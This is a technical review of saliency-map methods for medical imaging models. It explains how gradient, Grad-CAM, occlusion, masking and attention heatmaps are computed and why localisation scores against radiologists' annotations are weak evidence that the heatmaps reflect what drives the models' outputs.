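# Testing whether explanation heatmaps for medical image models are reliable, and carrying the tests over to vision-language models

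## How explanation heatmaps are made and what it means for one to be reliable

An explanation heatmap, also called a saliency map, scores each pixel or patch of an image by its supposed importance to a model's output. Radiology software usually shows it as a coloured layer over the scan, with warm colours where the scores are high. Heatmaps are the most widely used explanations for medical image models, but researchers have rarely checked whether they are right. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) cite a systematic review of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning, published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included an explanation method, and only one formally measured the explanation's quality.

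*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) begins with a chest X-ray model that outputs "cardiomegaly present", meaning that the heart is enlarged. The software adds a heatmap that is hot over the heart. The paper remarks that such a picture feels reassuring. But the heatmap does not show that the model detected the heart's size, found it too large or based its answer on that.

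The heart sits in nearly the same place on every frontal chest X-ray, so a heatmap can land on it just by highlighting the same area every time. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, compared boxes derived from heatmaps with control boxes of the same size in other positions, such as the centre of the image. For cardiomegaly the control scored a perfect 1.0, so a box in a fixed position is enough to find the heart. The model's answer may also not have come from the image at all. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model that Sadanandan and Behzadan examined, gave the same answer with and without the image 99.1% of the time, and *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) includes a category for systems that ignore it. A heatmap computed for such a model will still have a hottest spot. Even a model that does use the heart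 should probably use other parts of the image too. Radiologists judge enlargement by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, so part of the evidence is at the ribs.

### From a model and an image to a heatmap

An attribution method computes a heatmap from a model, an image $x$ and a target score $f(x)$, the single number the heatmap should explain. An ordinary classifier produces one score per disease, and the target score is the one for the disease in question. Attribution methods differ in how they divide the credit for $f(x)$ among the pixels $x_i$.

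**Gradients.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

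$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The map is hottest at the pixels where a tiny change would change the score most. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. Taking the absolute value of the gradient removes the direction of the effect, so the map does not separate pixels that support the diagnosis from pixels that count against it (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024, *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*).

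**Integrated gradients.** A worse defect of the plain gradient is that it vanishes wherever the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-pixel example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the pixel gets no credit, although without it the output would have been 0. By the same reasoning, a collection of fluid so obvious that it has pushed the score to its ceiling could come out cold. Their remedy compares the image with a baseline $x'$, often an all-black picture:

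$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The method fades the image in from black, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel's value. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The pixels' scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

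The baseline needs more scrutiny on X-rays than on everyday photographs. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black has $x_i = x'_i$ and receives an attribution of exactly zero, even if the model relies on it. This matters for a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), which shows up as a dark area. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, treated the baseline as a setting to tune and chose between black and the average pixel value.

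**Grad-CAM.** Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, turn an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight those grids by their effect on the score:

$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

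Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ is the number of cells in it. Each feature map is weighted by its average influence on the score, and the heatmap is the weighted sum with negative values set to zero. The heatmap is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in some of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used and 7 × 7 in Qiu's. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid is 32 pixels across, so the heatmap looks smooth only because it has been enlarged, and it can't accurately outline a small nodule. The target can be any differentiable output, including the answer to a question, so the method can also be applied to models that handle text.

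**Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a patch in row $r$ and column $c$ the importance is

$$\delta_{r,c} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } (r,c) \text{ covered})$$

which is simply how far the score falls when that patch disappears. In one of their pictures, covering a dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball", since the dog had one. The price is one run of the model per patch: 256 runs for the 16 × 16 grid that Sadanandan and Behzadan use. Occlusion also undercounts evidence that appears twice. If both lungs show the same disease, hiding a patch of one may change very little.

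**Random masking.** RISE, the method of Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides many places at once. It draws $N$ random masks $M_n$, runs the model on each masked image $x \odot M_n$, and computes

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(i)$$

A pixel's importance is the model's average score over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible. To make the masks, the procedure enlarges small random grids smoothly and shifts them at random, so that the mask edges do not look like objects. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of sheep in which a standard classifier detected a cow; the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. RISE needs only the model's input and output score, so it works even when the model's internals are inaccessible. Because it samples masks at random, two runs give somewhat different maps. Xiong and colleagues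 used 64 masks per image, while Sadanandan and Behzadan used 320.

**Attention.** Nearly all current models that combine images and text are transformers. A transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch, and each piece of text, by a vector called a token. In every layer each token takes in a weighted mixture of other tokens, and the attention weights are the proportions of that mixture. In MedGemma-4B, an open medical model from Google, the image becomes 256 tokens in a 16 × 16 grid. Sadanandan and Behzadan read off the weight $W^{(l,h)}_{\text{last},i}$ that the last text token gives to each image token $i$, and average:

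$$H_i = \text{mean over layers } l \text{ and heads } h \text{ of } W^{(l,h)}_{\text{last},i}$$

Heads are parallel sets of attention weights within one layer. The map averages attention over layers 10 to 20 and is hot where the token just before the answer draws most of its content. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses the same layers, stretches the grid to the size of the image and keeps the hottest tenth.

The trouble is that tokens do not stay put. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, observe that the layers keep mixing them, so that after a few layers the token in the heart's position also carries information from everywhere else, and a large weight on that token no longer means a large weight on the heart. Their correction, attention rollout, multiplies the proportions back down to the input:

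$$\tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}, \qquad A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I$$

Rollout traces how much of each original patch ends up in a later token, with the identity matrix $I$ representing the part of each token that a layer passes on unchanged. In a small language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, raw attention at the last layer had a correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out words one at a time, while rollout at the same layer had a correlation of 0.71.

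That is a real improvement, but it was shown on an encoder, where every token can attend to every other. Models that write text are decoders, whose tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout on a decoder will be biased towards the start of the sequence unless one corrects for it. *AtMan* (2023) applied an adapted rollout to a generative model and got large artefacts on the last two image patches.

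Raw attention and rollout also take no target score, so the map for "yes" is identical to the map for "no". Some hybrids fix this by multiplying the attention weights by the gradient of a target score, which seems to matter a good deal. In a study of breast MRI, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed the target by averaging the gradient-based maps over all classes, and the maps lost most of their lead over pure attention maps.

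Speed may explain some of attention's popularity. On chest X-ray questions, Xiong and colleagues measured about 0.4 seconds per image for attention, 0.5 for Grad-CAM, roughly 2.5 for occlusion and RISE, and 7.6 for integrated gradients.

### The target score when the model also takes text

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text together, and there are two kinds. A dual-encoder model, such as CLIP or its medical relative MedCLIP, has one network that turns the image into a vector $u(x)$ and another that turns a sentence $t$ into a vector $v(t)$. The output is their similarity, usually the cosine of the angle between them:

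$$s(x,t) = \frac{u(x)\cdot v(t)}{\lVert u(x)\rVert\,\lVert v(t)\rVert}$$

A vision-language model that measures the similarity between images and text can classify an X-ray by comparing it with "the heart is enlarged" and "the heart is of normal size" and choosing the closer sentence. The target score for the heatmap can be either the similarity to the first sentence or the difference between the two similarities. Anything that makes the image resemble a chest X-ray with a visible heart raises both similarities, so a heatmap for the first sentence alone will give credit to the heart's mere presence. Using the difference cancels most of that credit.

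A generative VLM, such as MedGemma, writes an answer word by word after taking in an image and a question. At each step it assigns a raw score $z$ to every possible next token. For a yes/no question the natural target is the margin

$$m(x) = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$$

Suppose the margin is 2.0 on the full image and 0.5 with the heart covered. Occlusion then assigns the heart a score of 1.5, even though the model answers "yes" both times. Heatmaps use the margin because it can change when the answer doesn't.

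Longer answers have no margin. There the target is the log-probability of the whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$, given the question $q$:

$$\log p(y \mid x, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t})$$

Xiong and colleagues use a variant of this in their method. They keep the model's original answer, cover a region of the image, run the model again on the same text, and add up the drops in each token's log-probability, counting any rise as zero. Keeping the text fixed avoids the randomness of generating a new answer. However, the sum includes every word, so a region can gain importance because covering it made some phrasing less likely, even if the diagnosis was unaffected.

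Simonyan and colleagues faced a simpler form of this problem in 2013, when they generated images to maximise a model's output for a class. They preferred the raw class score to the probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of competing classes fall. The same model and X-ray can therefore produce quite different heatmaps for different target scores, and a heatmap published without its target score is hard to interpret. Negative answers are awkward to explain with any target score because a finding like "no nodule" has no location. In the breast MRI study, the heatmaps for a scan without a lesion differed widely between methods.

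### Plausible, faithful, stable, useful

People who call a heatmap "good" may mean any of four things. A heatmap is *plausible* if it looks right to a clinician. It is *faithful* if the regions it marks drive the model's output; Poolpol and colleagues require it to mark all such regions and no others. It is *stable* if it stays nearly the same when nothing relevant has changed, for instance on a second run or after a change to the image that is too faint to see. It is *useful* if clinicians make better decisions with it than without it.

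A model can score well without relying on signs of the disease itself. For example, if one of two hospitals admits far more patients with pneumonia and puts a small metal letter in the corner of each X-ray, a model trained on images from both can score well by detecting the letter. This example is invented, but Aktas and colleagues describe similar real cases, in which pneumonia models relied on features of a particular institution's imaging and pneumothorax models relied on the chest drains used to treat the condition.

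A heatmap that marks the letter is faithful but implausible. It doesn't help a radiologist diagnose a patient, because it shows nothing about the lungs, but it is very useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, because it shows that the model relies on the letter. If another attribution method, applied to the same model, marks a hazy patch in the lower lung, that heatmap is plausible but unfaithful. Aktas and colleagues consider this case more worrying, because nobody can distinguish it from a plausible, faithful heatmap by looking.

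Stability is limited evidence that a heatmap method is reliable. A procedure that coloured both lungs red on every X-ray would be perfectly stable, and its maps would look plausible for pneumonia, but they would contain no information about the model. Instability doesn't always mean the method is at fault, either. Poolpol and colleagues cite work in which imperceptible, deliberately designed changes to an image altered its saliency map. If those changes also made the model rely on different evidence, a faithful map should have changed.

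### Three suspects when the heatmap misses

Suppose a radiologist has drawn a box around a nodule in the right lung, the model answers "nodule present", and the heatmap shows low values inside the box. The mismatch could come from the model, the attribution method or the annotation.

The model may never have used the nodule, in which case the heatmap is right and the answer was lucky or came from a shortcut. Petsiuk and colleagues object to scoring heatmaps against human-drawn boxes for this reason. A classifier may recognise a car by the road beneath it, and a heatmap that correctly marks the road then scores lower. Xiong and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch is common in medical images, where many correct answers failed their test of dependence on the region experts marked.

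Alternatively, the model may have used the nodule, but the attribution method failed to show it. This can happen when the model's score has levelled off, the heatmap's grid is too coarse for the lesion, or the tokens have already mixed information from different parts of the image.

People often forget that the annotation may be at fault. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, takes its labels from a program that searched the written reports for findings. Qiu cites a review in which radiologists looked at about 700 images from this collection and one other. The share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the dataset's documentation states. Each of the collection's 984 boxes was drawn by one radiologist who had already seen the program's keyword, and a radiologist told to find a nodule may well mark one that isn't there. An accurate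 box can also mislead if it covers only part of the evidence, as a box around the heart does for the cardiothoracic ratio.

Comparing a heatmap with a box cannot show whether a mismatch comes from the model, the heatmap method, or the box, and a match is equally ambiguous. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of reliably separated errors by the model, errors by the method, and artifacts of altering the image, so they turned to axioms instead. One is that a method must give some credit to a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output. Another is that two networks with identical outputs on every input must receive identical heatmaps. These axioms usefully rule out some methods in advance, but they do not explain why a particular heatmap has low values over a particular nodule. Finding that out requires changing one factor while holding the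 others fixed, by scrambling the model's weights, hiding the region, or moving the box.

How much a reference region can prove also depends on its kind. The evidence on VLMs comes mostly from five collections of chest X-rays.

| Dataset | Annotation |
|---|---|
| CheXlocalize | Radiologists' pixel-level outlines of findings; ten findings in the part used by Sadanandan and Behzadan |
| PadChest | Radiologists' boxes round findings on some of the images; the PadChest-GR version links findings to boxes |
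| VinDr-CXR | Radiologists' boxes round findings |
| MIMIC-CXR | Written radiology reports, no boxes of its own |
| ImaGenome | Boxes added to MIMIC-CXR images, covering named anatomical regions and the findings in them |

A box includes healthy tissue at its corners that an outline of the lesion leaves out, so the same heatmap can score differently against each. Boxes also differ greatly in size between datasets. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, one method (attention weighted by gradients) marked areas so large that they contained nearly every reference box. On average, the boxes filled 39% of the marked area on ImaGenome, 23% on PadChest-GR and 8% on VinDr-CXR. It is therefore much easier for an imprecise heatmap to score well on ImaGenome than on VinDr-CXR.

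## Localisation tests: does the heatmap fall on the lesion?

A localisation test measures how well a heatmap matches a region that radiologists have marked. It needs only the model's heatmaps and any set of images with boxes or outlines, which is probably why researchers so often try it first. They developed the test on image classifiers, chiefly convolutional networks that read chest X-rays.

### The scores and a worked example

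Several of the scores require a yes-or-no map. The tester picks a threshold, keeps the pixels above it and discards the rest. With $A$ for the kept pixels, $G$ for the reference region and $|\cdot|$ for a count of pixels,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the lesion and the region the heatmap marks, divided by the total area the two cover together. Precision is the share of the marked area that lies on the lesion, and recall is the share of the lesion that the heatmap marks.

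Suppose a lesion covers 400 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image. The thresholded heatmap marks 1,600 pixels, and 300 of them lie on the lesion. The union is 1,600 + 400 − 300 = 1,700 pixels, so IoU is 300/1,700 = 0.18. Precision is 300/1,600 = 0.19 and recall is 300/400 = 0.75. A radiologist might well approve of this heatmap because it covers most of the lesion, even though an IoU of 0.18 looks very poor. A map of 1,600 pixels could score at most 0.25 on this lesion, even if it covered the whole lesion.

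The first row below repeats the example. The next two rows change the threshold, and the last two change the size of the lesion.

| Lesion (pixels) | Marked by heatmap | Overlap | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,600 | 300 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 400 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 5,000 | 400 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
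| 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The heatmap covers three quarters of the lesion in both of the last two rows, but IoU is 0.05 in the first and 0.60 in the second. A difference in IoU between nodules and enlarged hearts therefore partly reflects their difference in size.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids choosing a threshold. The tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision $P$ against recall $R$, and takes the area under the curve:

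$$\text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 P(R)\, dR$$

A perfect heatmap has an AUPRC of 1. A heatmap unrelated to the lesion scores about the share of the image that the lesion fills, 0.04 in the example. An AUPRC of 0.2 can therefore be poor for a large lesion and respectable for a tiny one. The more familiar ROC curve plots recall against the share of healthy pixels marked by mistake. It makes heatmaps of small lesions look better than they are because healthy pixels are so plentiful. In the example, the map marks only 1,300 of 9,600 healthy pixels, or 14%, although four fifths of the pixels it marks are healthy.

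The hit rate, also called the pointing game, looks only at the hottest pixel:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{hottest pixel of heatmap } i \text{ lies in } G_i\big]$$

It ignores the shape of the heatmap, so it suits coarse maps and findings with vague borders. Some versions accept a near miss. *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods* (Cerekci, Alis and colleagues, 2024), a study of mammograms, allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each box on images 512 pixels wide. For a box 40 pixels across, that margin roughly triples the target area.

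Finally, one can ask what share of the total heat falls inside the reference region. With $H(u)$ for the heatmap's value at pixel $u$ and $\Omega$ for the whole image,

$$\text{mass share} = \frac{\sum_{u \in G} H(u)}{\sum_{u \in \Omega} H(u)}, \qquad \text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{mass share}}{|G| / |\Omega|}$$

The mass share grows with the size of the region. Dividing it by the region's share of the image corrects for this and gives the enrichment. If 30% of the heat falls on the 400-pixel lesion, which covers 4% of the image, the enrichment is 0.30/0.04 = 7.5. Heat spread evenly over the image gives exactly 1. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) uses this ratio with the whole chest as the region, because hospitals frame the chest differently and the uncorrected share would change with the framing.

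### How much the scoring choices matter

The choice of threshold can change how methods rank. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, computed heatmaps with seven methods for 500 photographs of skin lesions and scored them against outlines of the lesions. One of the methods was LIME, which hides irregular patches of the image in many combinations and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. With the threshold at 0.3 of the heatmap's range, LIME came fourth with an IoU of 0.157. At 0.7 it came first with the same score, because the threshold made no difference to its patch-based maps while every other method's score fell. XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole segments of the image, fell from 0.278 to 0.148.

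Aksoy describes such changes as swings of more than 200 percentage points, but these are ratios of small numbers. Plain integrated gradients, which had the largest swing, went from an IoU of 0.09 to 0.02 and ranked last at all three thresholds that Aksoy compared. The reversal between LIME and XRAI is more troubling, because either method could have come out best in a paper that reported only one threshold.

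Aksoy's remedy is to integrate IoU over all thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. This puts XRAI first at 0.184, LIME second at 0.141 and plain integrated gradients last at 0.061. Integrating is an improvement but does not fully solve the original problem. Squaring every value in a heatmap keeps the pixels in the same order but changes which ones pass each threshold, so the integrated IoU changes. The AUPRC and the hit rate stay the same because they depend only on the order.

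Lesion size mattered about as much. On the small lesions in Aksoy's study, which filled up to about 7% of the image, Grad-CAM scored 0.046 and a variant of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image scored 0.096. On the large lesions, Grad-CAM rose to 0.171 and the variant stayed at 0.096, so which method scores better depends on the lesions in the test set.

Less obviously, the score also depends on which cases are counted. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, compared their chest X-ray model with an ordinary classifier explained by Grad-CAM and two related methods. When they counted only findings that were present and that the heatmap had marked, Grad-CAM++ led with a mean IoU of 0.238, against 0.168 for their model. When they also counted false alarms and missed findings, each of which scores zero, their model led with 0.069 against 0.054. Both calculations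 are legitimate, but the first measures the heatmap only on findings that are present, while the second also depends on how well the model decides whether a finding is present.

### What the heatmaps of classifiers scored

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran one of the first broad tests on medical images. They trained classifiers on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax and one with boxes around pneumonia. The classifiers performed well. Given one X-ray with the disease and one without, the main network ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time for pneumothorax and 94% for pneumonia. The researchers then scored eight heatmap methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, a smoothed version of each, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation (a gradient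 method that discards negative signals as it passes them back through the network), a combination of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, and XRAI.

For comparison, they trained two networks directly on the radiologists' markings: a U-Net to outline pneumothorax and a RetinaNet to draw boxes around pneumonia. They also made a very simple baseline by averaging all the reference regions from the training and validation images. This gives a single map, the same for every patient, with high values where the disease often occurs.

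| AUPRC | Pneumothorax (outlines) | Pneumonia (boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the reference regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average mask. Of the other seven methods, three, including Grad-CAM, were statistically level with the mask on pneumothorax and four were worse. On pneumonia, all seven scored lower than the mask. XRAI's scores on pneumothorax varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.240, larger than the mean, so it did well on some patients and very poorly on others.

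The average mask scores 0.465 on pneumonia without using the patient's X-ray, so a heatmap that scores 0.45 may reflect only where in the lungs pneumonia usually appears. Arun and colleagues also point out that scores are higher for pneumonia than for pneumothorax partly because pneumonia is marked with boxes, which are larger and simpler in shape than the outlines used for pneumothorax.

Still, the average mask is a harder baseline to beat than it seems. For pneumothorax it is built from more than 2,000 expert outlines, whereas the classifiers learned only from yes-or-no labels. A blurry heatmap that reliably picked the correct lung could score below the average mask and still tell a reader something about the individual patient. Losing to the mask therefore shows that a heatmap locates lesions poorly, but not that it is uninformative. The two smoothed methods have a perhaps more serious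 problem, which is that they located pneumonia better when Arun and colleagues replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones.

CheXlocalize (2022) came with a human benchmark. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings on 668 test X-rays. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Comparing their work with the reference shows how well a specialist agrees with it, and so how much agreement one can expect from a heatmap.

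The team behind the dataset tested seven heatmap methods. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, generally did best, but averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24.0% lower and its hit rate 29.4% lower than those of the second group of radiologists. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% on IoU and 65.9% on hit rate. Good classification did not guarantee good localisation. The model detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the heatmap's hottest point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

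The heatmaps did worst on small, long and irregular findings. IoU rose by 0.566 from the smallest lesion to the largest. Some of this rise comes from how IoU is calculated, since in the worked example it grows with the lesion even though recall stays fixed. But the gap between the heatmaps and the radiologists was also wider for these findings, and the radiologists were scored the same way. Grad-CAM's coarse grid, stretched here over images usually about 2,000 pixels wide, is therefore probably part of the cause.

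On two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), the heatmap had a higher IoU than the human benchmark. The lead for consolidation was 128.1%, but this is weak evidence that Grad-CAM locates consolidation better than a radiologist does, because the specialists disagreed with each other about where it was, which made the benchmark easy to beat. In the benchmark figures that Wienholt and colleagues reprint, the radiologists' chosen point fell inside the reference outline for only 51% of consolidations, the lowest rate of the ten findings. For atelectasis the rate was 87%, so the radiologists seem to have agreed on the place and differed over the extent. The heatmap's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

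The CheXlocalize team also found that IoU was higher when the model was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. Such a relation would let a clinician trust the heatmap more when the model is confident, but part of the correlation comes from the scoring. The scoring blanked the heatmap whenever the model's probability fell below a cut-off, so a finding present at low confidence automatically got an IoU of zero. On hit rate, with only true positives counted, the relation held for four findings out of ten.

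The gap remained in later studies. On 520 CheXlocalize findings, Chapagai and colleagues measured a hit rate of 0.575 for Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 and 0.381 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. Grad-CAM also explained the transformer poorly in other ways, so the lower figure may reflect the method more than the model. The same DenseNet scored 0.487 on X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data and 0.327 on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. Its scores for individual findings ranged from 0.964 for cardiomegaly at the training hospital to 0.053 for thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, in Hanoi. In the mammogram study, Cerekci and colleagues measured hit rates of 0.41 for Grad-CAM, 0.30 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.35 for a third related method, even with the margin around the boxes.

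### The controls a score needs

The 0.964 for cardiomegaly is below the perfect 1.0 that Qiu's control box scored for that finding, although the box always sat in the same place. A localisation score means little unless it is compared with the score of a map that contains no information about the patient. Four comparisons provide such a baseline, and a fifth provides an upper reference point.

| Control | How to make it | What a heatmap shows by beating it |
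|---|---|---|
| Random box | Place a box of the reference region's size at random inside the chest | It prefers the lesion to the chest in general |
| Shifted box | Move the reference region to a comparable place, such as the mirror position in the other lung | It prefers the lesion to similar tissue elsewhere |
| Average mask | Average the reference regions of other patients | It locates the finding better than general knowledge of where the finding occurs |
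| Shuffled heatmap | Score the heatmap of another patient who has the same finding | It contains information about this patient |
| Human readers | Ask a second group of radiologists to mark the same images | It agrees with the reference better than specialists do |

The random box has to stay inside the chest. Chapagai and colleagues found that the DenseNet's heatmaps typically put about 1.6 times as much heat on the chest as an even spread would. A heatmap that only avoided the black margins and the shoulders would therefore put more heat in the real box than in boxes scattered over the whole image. Shifted boxes work for a nodule, which could have been elsewhere, but not for a heart, which has no other plausible position. Any map that is always hot in the middle of the chest will put more heat in the heart's real box than in the shifted one.

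The shuffled heatmap handles both cases. Let $s(H_i, G_i)$ be any of the scores above for patient $i$, and let there be $n$ patients with the same finding. The part of the score that belongs to the individual patient is

$$\Delta_i = s(H_i, G_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(H_j, G_i)$$

If a method colours the heart red on every X-ray, other patients' heatmaps score almost as well as the patient's own, so $\Delta$ stays near zero however high the raw score is. $\Delta$ is large if the method highlights a nodule in whichever lung it appears. Shuffling the patches within a single heatmap is a weaker control, because it destroys the map's smoothness and anatomical layout as well as its information about the patient. A map can therefore score higher than its shuffled version because of smoothness or anatomy alone.

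Human readers are a reference point, not a strict ceiling, as the consolidation results showed. Their average hit rate also depends on the mix of findings. Wienholt and colleagues give the CheXlocalize radiologists a hit rate of 0.814, averaged over ten types of finding, while Chapagai and colleagues give 0.888, calculated over 520 individual findings of fewer types. Heatmaps and readers should therefore be compared on the same cases.

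### Low scores, high scores and shortcuts

When a heatmap misses the lesion, even a well-controlled score still doesn't show whether the model or the heatmap method failed. CheXlocalize acknowledges this ambiguity in its own results, which it takes as evidence against relying on heatmaps. Its greatest concern is that a hospital might reject a sound model because of a bad heatmap.

Cerekci and colleagues looked only at patients whom the model diagnosed correctly, since a model that recognised the cancer presumably used it. Grad-CAM's hit rate stayed at 0.41. Since the model detected 69% of the cancers, the hit rate among those it missed must have been about the same. Whether the hottest point fell on the cancer therefore had little to do with whether the model detected it.

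*MedicalPatchNet* makes it easier to separate attribution errors from other causes of a miss. The model cuts the X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each one with no information about the others, and averages the scores. These patch scores are the heatmap, so no separate attribution method can introduce errors about which patches counted. The model classified about as well as an ordinary network with the same backbone (areas under the ROC curve of 0.907 and 0.908 on the ten CheXlocalize findings). Its hit rate was 0.485, better than Grad-CAM's 0.376 but far below the radiologists' 0.814. Smoothing can cause some misses because it blurs the map somewhat, as can the size of the patches, which are coarse relative to a small nodule. The other misses must come from what the model used or from what the radiologists outlined. For cardiomegaly, Wienholt and colleagues suspect the outline, because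 a radiologist traces the whole heart while the model needs only the edges that show its size.

For other findings, the fault more likely lies in the model. In one X-ray that Wienholt and colleagues reproduce, the patient had no pneumothorax but the models reported one, and all four kinds of heatmap highlighted a chest tube, or drain. The heatmaps had exposed the same shortcut that Aktas and colleagues describe. A localisation test against outlines of pneumothorax would give such heatmaps a lower score because, as Arun and colleagues note, much of a chest tube may lie outside the outline.

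Wienholt and colleagues extend the point with a thought experiment about a fracture model that, like the pneumonia model with the metal letter, relies only on a marker. One heatmap method highlights the marker and another highlights bones at random. The random method will sometimes highlight a fracture and the correct one never will, so the random method scores higher on the localisation test. The example is extreme, but it shows that the test can rank methods in the wrong order, and that this happens with the models where a truthful explanation matters most.

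Real data can come close to it. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on MRI. It classified pituitary tumours correctly more than 94% of the time, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the tumour in only 7% of images. They cite earlier work that predicted the tumour type in this collection from information other than the tumour, such as the choice of slice through the head. The low hit rate could therefore reflect the network's use of a shortcut as easily as a bad heatmap.

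They then retrained the network with an added penalty whenever the heatmap of a flipped or cropped image failed to match the flipped or cropped heatmap of the original. The overall hit rate rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of heat inside the tumour from 11% to 18%. On three tests that hide or restore the highlighted regions, the retrained network's heatmaps did better on one, worse on another and the same on the third. The experiment used one dataset, one architecture and one random seed, so the exact figures are not very informative, but the results do show that a heatmap can move towards the lesion without clearly becoming a better account of what drives the output.

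High scores are no more reliable, even setting aside anatomy that all patients share. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heatmap concentrated on the chest is a sign that the model's finding is correct. They used the chest because a new patient's image has no lesion outline to compare against. Correct findings had more concentrated DenseNet heatmaps than false alarms in 48% of comparisons at the training hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi, where chance is 50%. The model's confidence did better at every site, with 61% to 69%, and adding the heatmap to an error detector based on confidence raised its score by at most about one percentage point. They explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which appears in the chest just as real disease does.

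Localisation scores correlate moderately with radiologists' opinions of heatmaps. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists rated heatmaps on a five-point scale without seeing the reference boxes, and their ratings correlated with IoU at 0.46 and 0.43. This makes sense because people who know where the disease is prefer a map that marks it. Localisation therefore measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Papers on new methods continue to blur the distinction. *MedLIME*, a variant of LIME that fills hidden regions with generated image content, outperformed competing methods on AUPRC against marked abnormalities. The paper presents this as a gain in reliability, but it would be safer to call it a gain in localisation.

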